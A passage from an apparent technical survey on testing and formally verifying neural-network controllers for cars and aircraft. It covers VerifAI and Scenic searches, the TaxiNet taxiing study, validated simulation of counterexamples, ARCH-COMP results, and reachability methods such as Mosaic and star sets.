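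To check that the misread picture caused the collisions, the researchers moved the obstacle from the middle of the picture to the side, where AlexNet recognises it. With the start kept at 27 mph and 45 metres, the robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09. For the start at 31 mph, it rose from −24.38 to 12.41.

The search found an isolated picture that Inception-v3 misclassified among many similar ones that it classified correctly. In that picture the car was 4.88 metres away, well inside radar range, so the same starting speeds led to a collision whether or not the classifier was right.

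In a second experiment, without the two imaginary classifiers, the researchers trained a network to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. It reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. They varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misclassified images. Most of the misclassified cases they simulated ended in a collision with the cow.

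### What the region of uncertainty guarantees

None of these regions is guaranteed. Breach uses only sampled starting states to estimate where the requirement holds. The region of uncertainty is the difference between two such estimates, so its edges are also approximate. The predicted image errors are interpolated. The firmest result is a collision in the full loop, though it still needs a check for numerical error.

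The subtraction can also miss dangerous starts, even with denser sampling, because a real classifier can be right in one frame and wrong in the next. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. If the classifier detects the waiting pedestrian throughout, the car stops before the crossing, and if it never does, the car is past the crossing before the pedestrian steps out. But if it misses the pedestrian for a second and then detects them, the car brakes late and is on the crossing when they step out. The subtraction discards this start because it passes with both imaginary classifiers, although a real classifier could cause a collision from it. The danger is smaller with a stationary obstacle, because earlier braking generally helps.

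Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support proofs, if a verifier could prove safety for the simplified systems and some systematic method could cover the region of uncertainty. Because of the crossing problem, the verifier would have to assume that the classifier could give either answer at every step. A cell proved safe under that assumption would be safe whatever images the camera produced, so the proof would need no model of images, and images would matter only for the remaining cells.

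### VerifAI and Scenic

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a general toolkit that searches over meaningful quantities instead of pixels. The user supplies a simulator, the code of the system and a requirement. VerifAI chooses a scene, the simulator renders the images and runs the closed loop, and VerifAI scores the result. The toolkit needs no access to the simulator's internals.

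The quantities that define a scene make up the *abstract feature space*. They can include the positions, headings and colours of all the cars on a road, as well as properties of the controller. Users can build the space from ranges and lists, or describe it in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program places objects relative to each other and to the road, and gives a probability distribution for whatever it leaves open. One program recreates a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit an autonomous car at an intersection while stopped traffic blocked the view from both cars. It puts the cars on named lanes and lets their positions vary, for example by placing one car 5 to 8 metres behind another. The researchers could use random variations of the scene to study how early a warning from the intersection would have to arrive to prevent the crash.

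VerifAI offers several *samplers* to pick points from the space. Uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence don't use the results of earlier simulations, but Bayesian optimisation and *cross-entropy* sampling do. Cross-entropy sampling repeatedly shifts its probability distribution towards the scenes that scored worst. In the 2019 version, a Scenic program had a fixed distribution that these feedback methods couldn't change. With a later extension, users can have a sampler set some of the program's values. For example, they can draw car colours from a realistic distribution and use Bayesian optimisation to set the distance between the cars.

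A *monitor* checks each trajectory against a requirement in metric temporal logic and returns either true or false, or a robustness value. Users can also write their own scoring code. In one test, a car had to change lanes around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones, and a neural network estimated the distance to the cones from camera images. VerifAI, using robustness values to guide its search, found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

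VerifAI stores the counterexamples in an *error table*, with one row per failure and one column per feature. For features with an order, such as distance, it can apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. For features without an order, such as the model of a car, it lists the most common values. An engineer can use the table to see what the failures have in common, or to direct the sampler towards similar scenes.

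VerifAI can also use the table to extend the network's training set. It can add misread images from the table, chosen at random or by similarity, or generate new images from the patterns that the analysis finds. Dreossi and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which such additions improved a network, but the next study gives a less favourable result.

### The aircraft-taxiing study

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the right wing and estimates two numbers, the distance from the centreline and the angle to it. A conventional controller turns these into a steering command. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane to find out when it fails. Boeing did not tell the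 Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where to look. (They later trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, and the figures below come from that copy.)

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers let it start up to 8 metres away, so they instead required it to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of a 30-second run. A Scenic program varied the starting position (two quantities), the heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain.

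Failures were so common that random sampling was enough. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of the runs the aircraft left the runway altogether. The harder task was to explain the failures. Plots of robustness against each quantity showed three patterns:

- TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the painted markings.
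- In the afternoon it did worse under a clear sky than under dark clouds, even though the images were bright.

The researchers found a possible cause of the afternoon failures by comparing images from different times of day. The aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it, though clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the failures, they simulated different times of day with and without shadows, keeping the aircraft's position fixed and the sky clear. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared in the simulations without shadows.

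To find out whether the network or the steering controller caused the failures, they reran the counterexamples with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. This substitution is similar to the always-right classifier of 2017. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

### What retraining achieved

Fremont and colleagues first retrained the network from scratch on images from the Scenic program they had used for the search, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same. One training set used random scenes, and another used scenes chosen with the Halton sequence. A third contained extra scenes from the start of the runway and the area around the intersection, where the network still did badly.

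| Training images | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, without any special emphasis on shadows or early mornings. The extra scenes helped at the intersection, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there, and performance worsened on the rest of the runway. The test runs came from the same Scenic program as the new training images, so the table does not show how the network would perform in conditions the program leaves out.

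A further experiment tested retraining on failures more directly. The network trained on random scenes met the requirement in 82% of runs. The researchers enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and continued training. With more random scenes, the rate rose to 85%. With images from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had concentrated on failures, it stayed at 82%. With images from the intersection only, it fell to 73%.

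VerifAI's sampler had located the weak spot. After about 1,200 runs, it had put 95% of its probability on starts between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, which includes the intersection. But training on more images of the weak spot made the network worse overall. This is one network and one task, and the researchers suspect that larger training sets would help. Still, adding a counterexample to the training data does not by itself repair the network, and the retrained network needs a fresh search over the whole feature space. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which the researchers call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

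### From counterexamples to probabilities

Scenic is still widely used. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, uses it to describe test scenes and notes that it works with common simulators such as CARLA and MetaDrive. Two recent tools from the same research community estimate how often a system fails instead of searching for a single failure.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines simulation with proofs checked by Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Its example is a braking system that uses the median of the distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is reliable if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser is reliable if there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate to within a given error, the median is too, however wrong the camera may be. A proof can therefore cover scenes that meet both conditions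 without any testing of the camera's network.

Such scenes made up 35% of the total, so all the simulations could go to the other 65%. After eight hours, the combined method showed that the system keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for simulation alone, both at 99.8% confidence. The result depends on the manufacturers' claims about the sensors and on an assumption about the brakes. The simulated camera only added a little random noise to the true distance and produced no images, so the example avoids the main difficulty of image-based control.

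Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, extend VerifAI to estimate failure rates on long routes from simulations of short ones. They simulate a neural driving policy 1,000 times on each of four pieces of road: a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. To estimate what happens on a straight followed by an intersection, they give more weight to the intersection runs whose starting states resemble those in which cars leave the straight. For one requirement, that the car never stay below a certain speed for more than three steps in a row, the estimate for this route was 70.7%, and direct simulation gave 67.5%.

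The method was less accurate for a different requirement, on a straight followed by the other three pieces in random order. Its estimate was almost 12 percentage points too high, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the states in which cars leave one piece and those in which the simulations of the next one start.

### What a sound verifier would still need

A counterexample from VerifAI shows that the controller fails in simulation. The shadow failures in the taxiing study depend on how X-Plane renders shadows, and only tests with real images can show whether real shadows have the same effect. The simulator also limits what the search can find. X-Plane appeared to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so Fremont and colleagues sampled rain only above that level, and the study has no results for drizzle.

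A sound verifier cannot directly take over when such a search ends. It must account for every image the network might receive from any state in a cell, and a flight simulator's renderer provides no equations for calculating those images. The network's size is another obstacle. Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for formal verification, and that engineers have to treat them as black boxes.

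One solution is to train a second, smaller network to imitate the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), for an X-Plane taxiing controller that reads greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Their image generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as the visibility of the centreline dashes. Connecting its output to the controller's input gives one network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starts with a moderate heading. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near the edge that point outwards.

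The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To measure what that leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This check does not cover conditions missing from the training images, which came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. Those were among the conditions in which TaxiNet, a similar system in the same simulator, had failed a year earlier. A proof of this kind and a VerifAI search can disagree without either being wrong, because they cover different sets of images.

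The two extra numbers are also a problem, because they have no physical meaning and nobody can say which range of them corresponds to real conditions. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) drop these numbers and generate one image for each state. They train the generator so that the controller responds to its images as it would to real ones, and accept errors in the background. This makes the reachable sets tighter, but one image per state cannot represent changes in light or weather.

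Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead use extra inputs that represent physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers a known set of conditions, if the generator renders them faithfully. The same model is also useful for search, because a falsifier can sample the few numbers that describe the images together with the starting state. In these experiments, uniform sampling found most of the failing trajectories.

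## From a failing simulation to a confirmed counterexample and an unsafe region

A falsifier stops as soon as its simulator returns a negative robustness value. Because the simulator computes this value approximately, the true trajectory may still satisfy the requirement, so the pipeline has to confirm the violation before it labels a cell "falsified". A confirmed counterexample shows a failure from only one starting state, and showing that a whole cell fails requires a separate proof.

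### How a simulator can report a false failure

Simulators advance in small time steps, and each step adds an error. The simplest method, forward Euler, treats the rate of change as constant during a step. The earlier example had a car braking at 4 m/s² towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead. From 15 m/s, the car needs 15²/8 metres to stop, or about 28.1. With half-second steps, Euler's method moves it at 15 m/s for the first half second, at 13 m/s for the next, and so on down to 1 m/s. These distances add up to 32 metres, so the simulated car hits the obstacle when it should stop in time. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the total is 28.9 metres and the car stops before the obstacle. Most simulators use more accurate methods, but a small error still matters when the margin is small. The gearbox run that reached 120.2 against a limit of 120 is a counterexample only if the simulated speed is accurate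 to within 0.2.

A step can also skip an event. Suppose the requirement is that the speed drops below 4 at some point, and it does so only briefly, between two samples. A program that reads only the samples records a violation. Switches cause similar trouble, because a simulator that notices a gear change one step late computes that step with the wrong gear. (The opposite mistake, missing a violation between samples, costs the search a counterexample but puts no false label on the map, since the cell then goes on to the verifier.)

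Rounding is usually harmless, but it matters at a boundary. Standard 64-bit floating point stores 1.3 as a number about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ too large. The initial set of the double-pendulum problem ends at exactly 1.3 in every dimension, so a simulation from that corner starts just outside the set. An error in the last digit can also change the chosen action when a network picks the highest-scoring action and the top two scores nearly tie.

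The simulator and the verifier may use different models. The ARCH-COMP problems for neural controllers describe continuous motion, but they also have discrete-time versions defined by the forward Euler rule. In a discrete version of the braking car with half-second steps, the crash from 15 m/s would be a real counterexample. A pipeline therefore has to confirm its counterexamples in the verifier's model, or the final map will mix labels from two systems.

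A verdict without a starting state is hard to check for any of these errors. In one competition problem, a network controls the rotation of a rigid body, and three tools proved that the body avoids the unsafe set. For immrax, which treats the network as acting continuously, Sasaki and colleagues list the result as "falsified" in their table but write in the text that the tool verified the problem. They give no counterexample that would settle which is correct.

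### Validated simulation

A reachability tool can check a failing run through validated simulation, which starts from that run's initial state instead of the whole initial set.

1. Enclose the failing state in a box that is just large enough to cover rounding.
2. At each control instant, bound the network's output over the current enclosure.
3. Compute an enclosure that is guaranteed to contain the plant's state during the next control period.
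4. Compare the enclosure with the unsafe set. If the whole enclosure lies inside the unsafe set at some time, the true state does too, and the counterexample is confirmed.
5. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe set up to the horizon, discard the failure as a numerical artefact. If it overlaps the unsafe set only partly, repeat the computation with smaller steps or a more accurate method.

The braking car shows all three outcomes. It crashes if it needs more than 30 metres to stop. During a step of length *h*, its speed falls from *v* to *v* − 4*h*, so it covers at least (*v* − 4*h*)*h* metres and at most *vh*. Adding up the lower and upper bounds separately gives an interval that must contain the true stopping distance. The Euler simulation always returns the upper end of this interval.

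| Starting speed (m/s) | Step (s) | Simulated distance (m) | Guaranteed interval (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 36 | 28 to 36 | undecided |
| 16 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 to 32.8 | crash confirmed |
| 15 | 0.5 | 32 | 24.5 to 32 | undecided |
| 15 | 0.1 | 28.88 | 27.38 to 28.88 | no crash |
| 15.5 | 0.1 | 30.81 | 29.26 to 30.81 | undecided |
| 15.5 | 0.001 | 30.039 | 30.0235 to 30.039 | crash confirmed |

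With half-second steps, the simulated car crashes from both 15 and 16 m/s, and both intervals straddle the 30-metre boundary. Smaller steps confirm the crash from 16 m/s and rule out the one from 15 m/s. Confirming the crash from 15.5 m/s takes much smaller steps because the car overshoots by only 3 centimetres. If the car stopped exactly at the obstacle, its interval would straddle the boundary at any step size, and the pipeline would eventually have to stop reducing the step and leave the failure unconfirmed.

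Other requirements need a slightly different test. A run violates "eventually reach the goal" only if it stays outside the goal for the entire time window, so to confirm this, the enclosure must stay outside the goal for that long. In general, the tool can calculate robustness as an interval by applying the rules for "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" to the lower and upper ends separately. The violation is certain if the upper end is negative.

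Real tools bound the motion more tightly than this example does. JuliaReach uses Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial in time and the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. It computes them with interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. When a network chooses from a list of actions, a tool must also check that every state in the enclosure leads to the same choice. CROWN-Reach does this at every step in its safety proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance problem.

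### Confirmed failures in the 2026 competition

CORA and JuliaReach both used validated simulation in the 2026 ARCH competition. CORA applies it to failing random runs, while JuliaReach's developers choose the starting point themselves.

For the double pendulum, all four values must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach started from the same corner as CROWN-Reach's failing simulation, with all four values at 1.3, and confirmed a violation within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. In another problem, a network controls a simple model of an airplane, whose sideways position must stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest initial value in each dimension and confirmed a violation within 0.7 seconds. CORA also confirmed violations of both requirements.

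These checks take little compute because the enclosure starts with almost no width and only has to stay narrow until the violation. JuliaReach confirmed the double-pendulum failure in 0.4 seconds with an error tolerance of 10⁻². Proving the requirement for the other double-pendulum controller took 14 minutes, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and the initial set split into 72 boxes.

### The falsification competition's validator

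The competition's falsification category has a different check, an independent validator that the organisers have run on teams' submitted results since 2021. For each run, a team reports the starting conditions, the input signal, whether it expects a violation and, if available, the robustness. The validator checks that the input stays within the allowed ranges, that the verdict is correct, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues say the validator is meant to catch technical and human errors, and that they saw no sign of cheating.

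One mismatch concerned FalCAuN, which observes the system's signals at fixed intervals, learns a finite-state machine that imitates the system, and searches that machine for violations. FalCAuN interprets the logic in discrete time, which ignores some of the behaviour between observations, so the validator could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, particularly for requirements containing "eventually".

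The unconfirmed results included violations of CC4, a requirement on a line of five cars. It requires that, at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch in which the last two cars stay at least 8 apart begin within the next 30 seconds. FalCAuN placed its control points 5 seconds apart on this model. Suppose the cars keep that distance from second 7 to second 12. That stretch contains neither the whole interval from 5 to 10 nor the one from 10 to 15, so a tool that can only start and end a stretch at multiples of five would miss it and could report a violation where there is none. FalCAuN now accounts for the highest and lowest values between control points, but this prevents the error only if the temporal operators are not nested, and CC4 nests three of them.

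Another mismatch came from the file format. In a model of an engine's fuel control, the requirement AFC27 applies only while the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. At 61.2 degrees the model enters a different mode that has its own requirement. ARIsTEO found violations with angles just below 61.2 degrees. The rules limited the number of digits to keep the files small, so the export to a text file rounded these angles to exactly 61.2, and the validator rejected the inputs as invalid. Khandait and colleagues conclude that both results were correct.

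Part-X reported violations of AFC27 and of a related requirement in all ten runs, but the validator confirmed none of them. The organisers plan to investigate such unexplained discrepancies and have not ruled out bugs in the validator. The validator doesn't yet support the F-16 model or the five synthetic benchmarks.

A careful pipeline needs both the validator and validated simulation. The validator can detect a wrong input range or a different reading of the logic, which validated simulation inside a single tool might miss. But the validator doesn't bound numerical error, so it will accept a false counterexample if it makes the same integration error as the team's simulator.

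### One witness or every state

A confirmed counterexample is enough to label a cell "falsified", but labeling it "wholly unsafe" requires a proof that every initial state in the cell fails. The failures that CORA and JuliaReach confirmed for the airplane and the double pendulum rest on one trajectory per tool, so they do not show whether most of the initial set fails or only a small part of it.

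If the counterexample violates the requirement by a clear margin, a bound on how quickly the outcome changes with the starting state can prove that nearby starts also fail. From 16 m/s, the braking car needs 32 metres to stop but has only 30. At speeds up to 16 m/s, the stopping distance *v*²/8 changes by at most 4 metres for each m/s. Starting up to 0.5 m/s slower therefore shortens it by less than 2 metres, so every speed from 15.5 to 16 m/s leads to a crash. This argument needs a proven bound for the whole closed loop, including the network. Such bounds are often so loose that the resulting unsafe region is tiny.

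### Reachable sets inside the unsafe set

A verifier can also start from the whole cell. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and Yang, 2020) proves safety by checking that the over-approximated reachable set misses the unsafe set. To prove that a cell is wholly unsafe, a verifier must show that the over-approximation lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some time. Validated simulation applies the same test to a single point.

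The braking car's cell from 15.6 to 16 m/s passes the test because its stopping distances, from 30.42 to 32 metres, all exceed 30 metres. The cell from 15 to 16 m/s correctly fails because its distances range from 28.1 to 32 metres, so some are below 30.

The test can also fail on a cell that is wholly unsafe. For example, a cell might contain robots that drive straight at an obstacle 10 metres away and 1 metre deep, at speeds between 1 and 2 m/s. The fastest robot would be inside the obstacle from 5 to 5.5 seconds, and the slowest would not reach it until 10 seconds. Every start leads to a collision, but the robots are never all inside the obstacle at the same time. It helps to use smaller cells, or to add a variable to the model that switches from 0 to 1 at a collision and stays there. The tool then only has to show that the variable is 1 at the end for every start.

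This route requires the same assumptions as a safety proof with the same tool. The plant may be nonlinear, but the tool must be able to bound the network's activation functions. CORA, for example, handles ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Backward reachability finds the states that lead into the unsafe set within one control period, then the states that lead into those, and so on. In an invented example, a car's sideways deviation *x* from the centre of its lane grows by half in each control period, and a controller with a single neuron subtracts 0.5 × max(0, *x* − 1). A deviation of 2 metres or more is unsafe.

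The neuron divides the possible deviations into two pieces. Up to 1 metre the controller does nothing, so the next deviation is 1.5*x*. Above 1 metre, the next deviation is *x* + 0.5. Working backwards from 2 metres gives:

- one period earlier: *x* + 0.5 ≥ 2, so *x* ≥ 1.5
- two periods earlier: *x* + 0.5 ≥ 1.5, so *x* ≥ 1
- three periods earlier: 1.5*x* ≥ 1, so *x* ≥ 0.67

Every start from 0.67 metres upwards is therefore unsafe within three periods. A start at 0.7, for example, leads to 1.05, 1.55 and 2.05. This exact calculation finds the whole unsafe region without simulation.

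Tools can compute backward steps exactly if the plant moves in discrete linear steps and the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For curved, continuous motion, tools have to approximate, and the kind of approximation determines which label they can assign. An *inner approximation* of the unsafe starts contains only unsafe starts, so any cell inside it is wholly unsafe. An *over-approximation* contains all the unsafe starts and perhaps some safe ones, so any cell outside it is safe.

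Inner approximations also exist for forward reachable sets, but they prove something weaker. An inner approximation contains only states that the loop reaches from the cell, so if it intersects the unsafe set, at least one start in the cell leads to a violation. This falsifies the cell, although the calculation may not identify the start.

JuliaReach's software can propagate sets through a network both forward and backward, but a purely backward computation may waste effort on states that the closed loop never visits.

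### VerSAILLE and Mosaic

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced a way to find all the states in which a network takes an unsafe action, without computing reachable sets for the plant. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule giving the actions known to be safe in each state. Someone must first prove, in a logic for systems that combine programs and differential equations, that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever.

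For a car following another, the envelope covers states in which the distance is at least *v*²/(2*B*), where *v* is the relative speed and *B* is the strongest braking. With *B* = 4, this is the stopping distance *v*²/8 from the braking example. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows another acceleration only if starting full braking at the next control instant could still prevent a crash.

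VerSAILLE, the first part of the method, turns the envelope into a condition on the network alone, which is that the network must choose an allowed action in every state the envelope covers. If it does, the closed loop is safe with no time limit. The condition usually contains squares, products and many combinations of "and" and "or", which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. Mosaic, the second part, breaks the condition down as follows.

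1. Surround each curved constraint with straight-line bounds.
2. Divide the network's input space into pieces, each with a simpler question that has only linear constraints.
3. Give each question to an existing network verifier.
4. If the verifier finds a bad input, record which neurons are active there. The network computes one linear formula (plus a constant) on the whole region where the same neurons are active.
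5. Use an exact solver to check whether this region contains a violation of the original, curved condition. Discard the region if it doesn't.
6. Continue until no bad inputs are left outside the recorded regions.

For piecewise linear networks, Teuber and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a violation whenever one exists and never reports a false one. The division into pieces also saves a lot of work. For one of the collision-avoidance networks below, simply expanding the condition could produce up to 39 trillion questions, while Mosaic generated about 19,000.

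A recorded region may contain safe inputs as well as unsafe ones. The network follows a single formula throughout each region, and one violation is enough for the region to be recorded. In the lane example, the piece above 1 metre would count as a counterexample region for a single control period because a car at 1.5 metres becomes unsafe in the next period, even though a car at 1.2 metres does not. Together, the regions include every bad input, so all inputs outside them lead to allowed actions. To find the wholly unsafe part of a region, an engineer could insert the network's formula into the original condition and use the solver to check whether any state in a given cell leads to an allowed action. If none does, the network takes a forbidden action everywhere in that cell.

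### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues tested their method on networks that advise pilots how to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A separate network handles each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They analyzed encounters with other aircraft in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the horizontal distance becomes critical. They ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. The computations ran on a laptop processor.

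| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 |
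| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 |

Finding every failure takes much more work than finding one, as the last column shows. After "descend at 1,500 ft/min", the first counterexample appeared within about two minutes, but the complete list took more than five hours. In one simulated case, the network issued a climb advisory and then reversed it, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. The "do not climb" network needed the exact solver in step 5 because the straight-line bounds alone produced false counterexamples. Both "safe" results hold only for level flight. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

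### From a forbidden action to a crash

An envelope may forbid some harmless actions, so a forbidden action does not always cause a crash. For the car-following problem, the researchers therefore ran simulations from starting states sampled from the regions, and at least one run ended in a crash. That crash was also simulated, so it needs the same confirmation as any other simulated crash.

About 3% of the inputs to this controller led to unsafe actions. The researchers retrained the network in two rounds, with about 13% of the training runs starting inside the counterexample regions. Mosaic then proved the retrained network safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over. Training on failures did not improve the taxiing network, but the car's state has only two dimensions, and the researchers could choose starting points from a complete list of the bad regions.

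Random simulation can miss rare failures. In one test, a controller steering an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. Mosaic then took 4.1 hours to map the potentially unsafe actions, which covered large parts of the input space, and found 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. The failures required specific sequences of gusts that almost never occurred in the random simulations.

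The method needs a proven envelope for the plant, whose dynamics may be nonlinear. The aircraft tests reused an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already published. Mosaic also requires a piecewise linear network, although the theory behind VerSAILLE extends to sigmoid and tanh functions. The largest networks in these tests had 270 neurons, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

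## Handing the rest to a sound verifier

No verifier can prove a cell safe as it stands if it contains a confirmed counterexample, so the pipeline passes only the other cells to the verifier. The search has proved nothing about these cells, but its simulations can show which ones to try first and which are probably too large for a proof.

### What the search passes on

For each unbroken cell, the falsifier can record the lowest robustness of any run, which is an upper limit on how much over-approximation a proof can tolerate. Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle, and the closest run from one cell comes within 5.5 metres, so its robustness is 0.5. The cell's true minimum may be lower, because the search may have missed the worst start. If the verifier's over-approximation reaches 2 metres closer to the obstacle than the car can get, it will include distances of 3.5 metres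 or less, and the proof will fail. The pipeline would do better to split this cell straight away. In a cell where no run came closer than 11 metres, the same over-approximation leaves room for a proof, though a run that the search missed could come closer.

Nobody knows the excess before the attempt, but the pipeline can estimate it from earlier attempts on cells of similar size.

The same record can determine which cells to verify first. Starting with the highest robustness usually proves the largest part of the initial set before the budget runs out. Starting with the lowest makes more sense for an engineer who mainly wants to know whether the controller can fail, since a missed failure is more likely in a cell with a near miss. Both orders assume that robustness values are comparable across cells. If a requirement mixes engine speed and road speed, a robustness of 400 in one cell may be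 closer to a violation than a robustness of 5 in another.

Simulations can also show when a proof needs the most precision. In ARCH-COMP's unicycle problem, a simple model of a car must reach a small target region within 10 seconds. JuliaReach's developers saw in simulations that the car reaches the target only at the last moment. They split the initial set into 21 boxes and evaluated the reachable set at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the whole last time step, which gave a tighter result. The proof took 7 seconds to compute.

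Handing over the model itself still takes manual work. The competition shares plants as plain code, such as MATLAB functions, and requirements as a text file, and each team extracts the equations for its own tool. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single file that would also state the control period and how the controller connects to the plant. Without such a file, a translation error can leave the falsifier and the verifier analyzing different systems.

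### One control period of reachability analysis

The algorithm that Xiang and Johnson published in 2018 shows the basic pattern. It repeats these steps for every control period:

1. Take the set of states the plant may be in when the controller reads its inputs, and work out which measurements the network may receive.
2. Enclose all the outputs the network could give for those measurements.
3. Hold the output constant, and enclose every state the plant could pass through during the period under any output in that enclosure.
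4. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

The verifier compares the enclosures with the unsafe set. For the car-following problem, it goes through these steps 50 times.

The second step works through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1 before applying its activation function, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum is smallest when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which gives −2, and largest when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives 3. In general, the minimum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight, and the maximum does the reverse. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying them to the two ends gives the range of the neuron's output. In this example, ReLU gives a range of 0 to 3. The output ranges for one layer then become the input ranges for the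 next.

This calculation is fast. For a network with two inputs and seven hidden neurons, Xiang and Johnson's program took 0.06 seconds with the input set divided into 100 boxes, and 0.38 seconds with 2,500. But the calculation treats every input as independent. If *a* and *b* in the example always had the same value, the sum would be 1 − *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, and most of the range from −2 to 3 would be unreachable.

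### Why the excess grows with time and cell size

The same loss occurs between the network and the plant, and is more harmful there because it repeats every control period. In a simple example, a cart is *x* metres from its target. Every half second, a network reads *x* and sets the velocity to −*x*, so the cart covers half the remaining distance before the next reading. The cell contains all starting distances from 1 to 2 metres.

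After one period, the cart is actually between 0.5 and 1 metre away. A verifier that stores position and velocity as separate ranges records only that the position was between 1 and 2 metres and the velocity between −2 and −1 m/s. It has to include a cart that starts at 1 metre and moves at −2 m/s, and one that starts at 2 metres and moves at −1 m/s. Neither combination can occur, but including them widens the computed range to between 0 and 1.5 metres.

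| Control periods | True range (m) | Computed range (m) | True width (m) | Computed width (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.875 | 0.125 | 3.375 |

The true width halves in each period, while the computed width grows by 50%. After ten periods, the true range is about a millimetre wide and the computed one almost 58 metres.

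A smaller starting cell helps only briefly. If the cell is a tenth as wide, the computed range is a tenth as wide at every step, but it still reaches 5.8 metres after ten periods. Halving the cell delays the growth by fewer than two periods.

A better way to represent the sets removes the problem in this example. The position can be written as 1.5 + 0.5*a*, where *a* is between −1 and 1. The velocity is then −1.5 − 0.5*a*, with the same *a*, and half a second later the position is 0.75 + 0.25*a*, which gives exactly the true range of 0.5 to 1 metre. *Star sets* use this idea, with several such variables and linear constraints on them. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe a verifier that uses star sets to express the plant's state and the control input through the same variables. They report that, for linear plants, this eliminates the explosive growth in excess they had seen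 with an older method.

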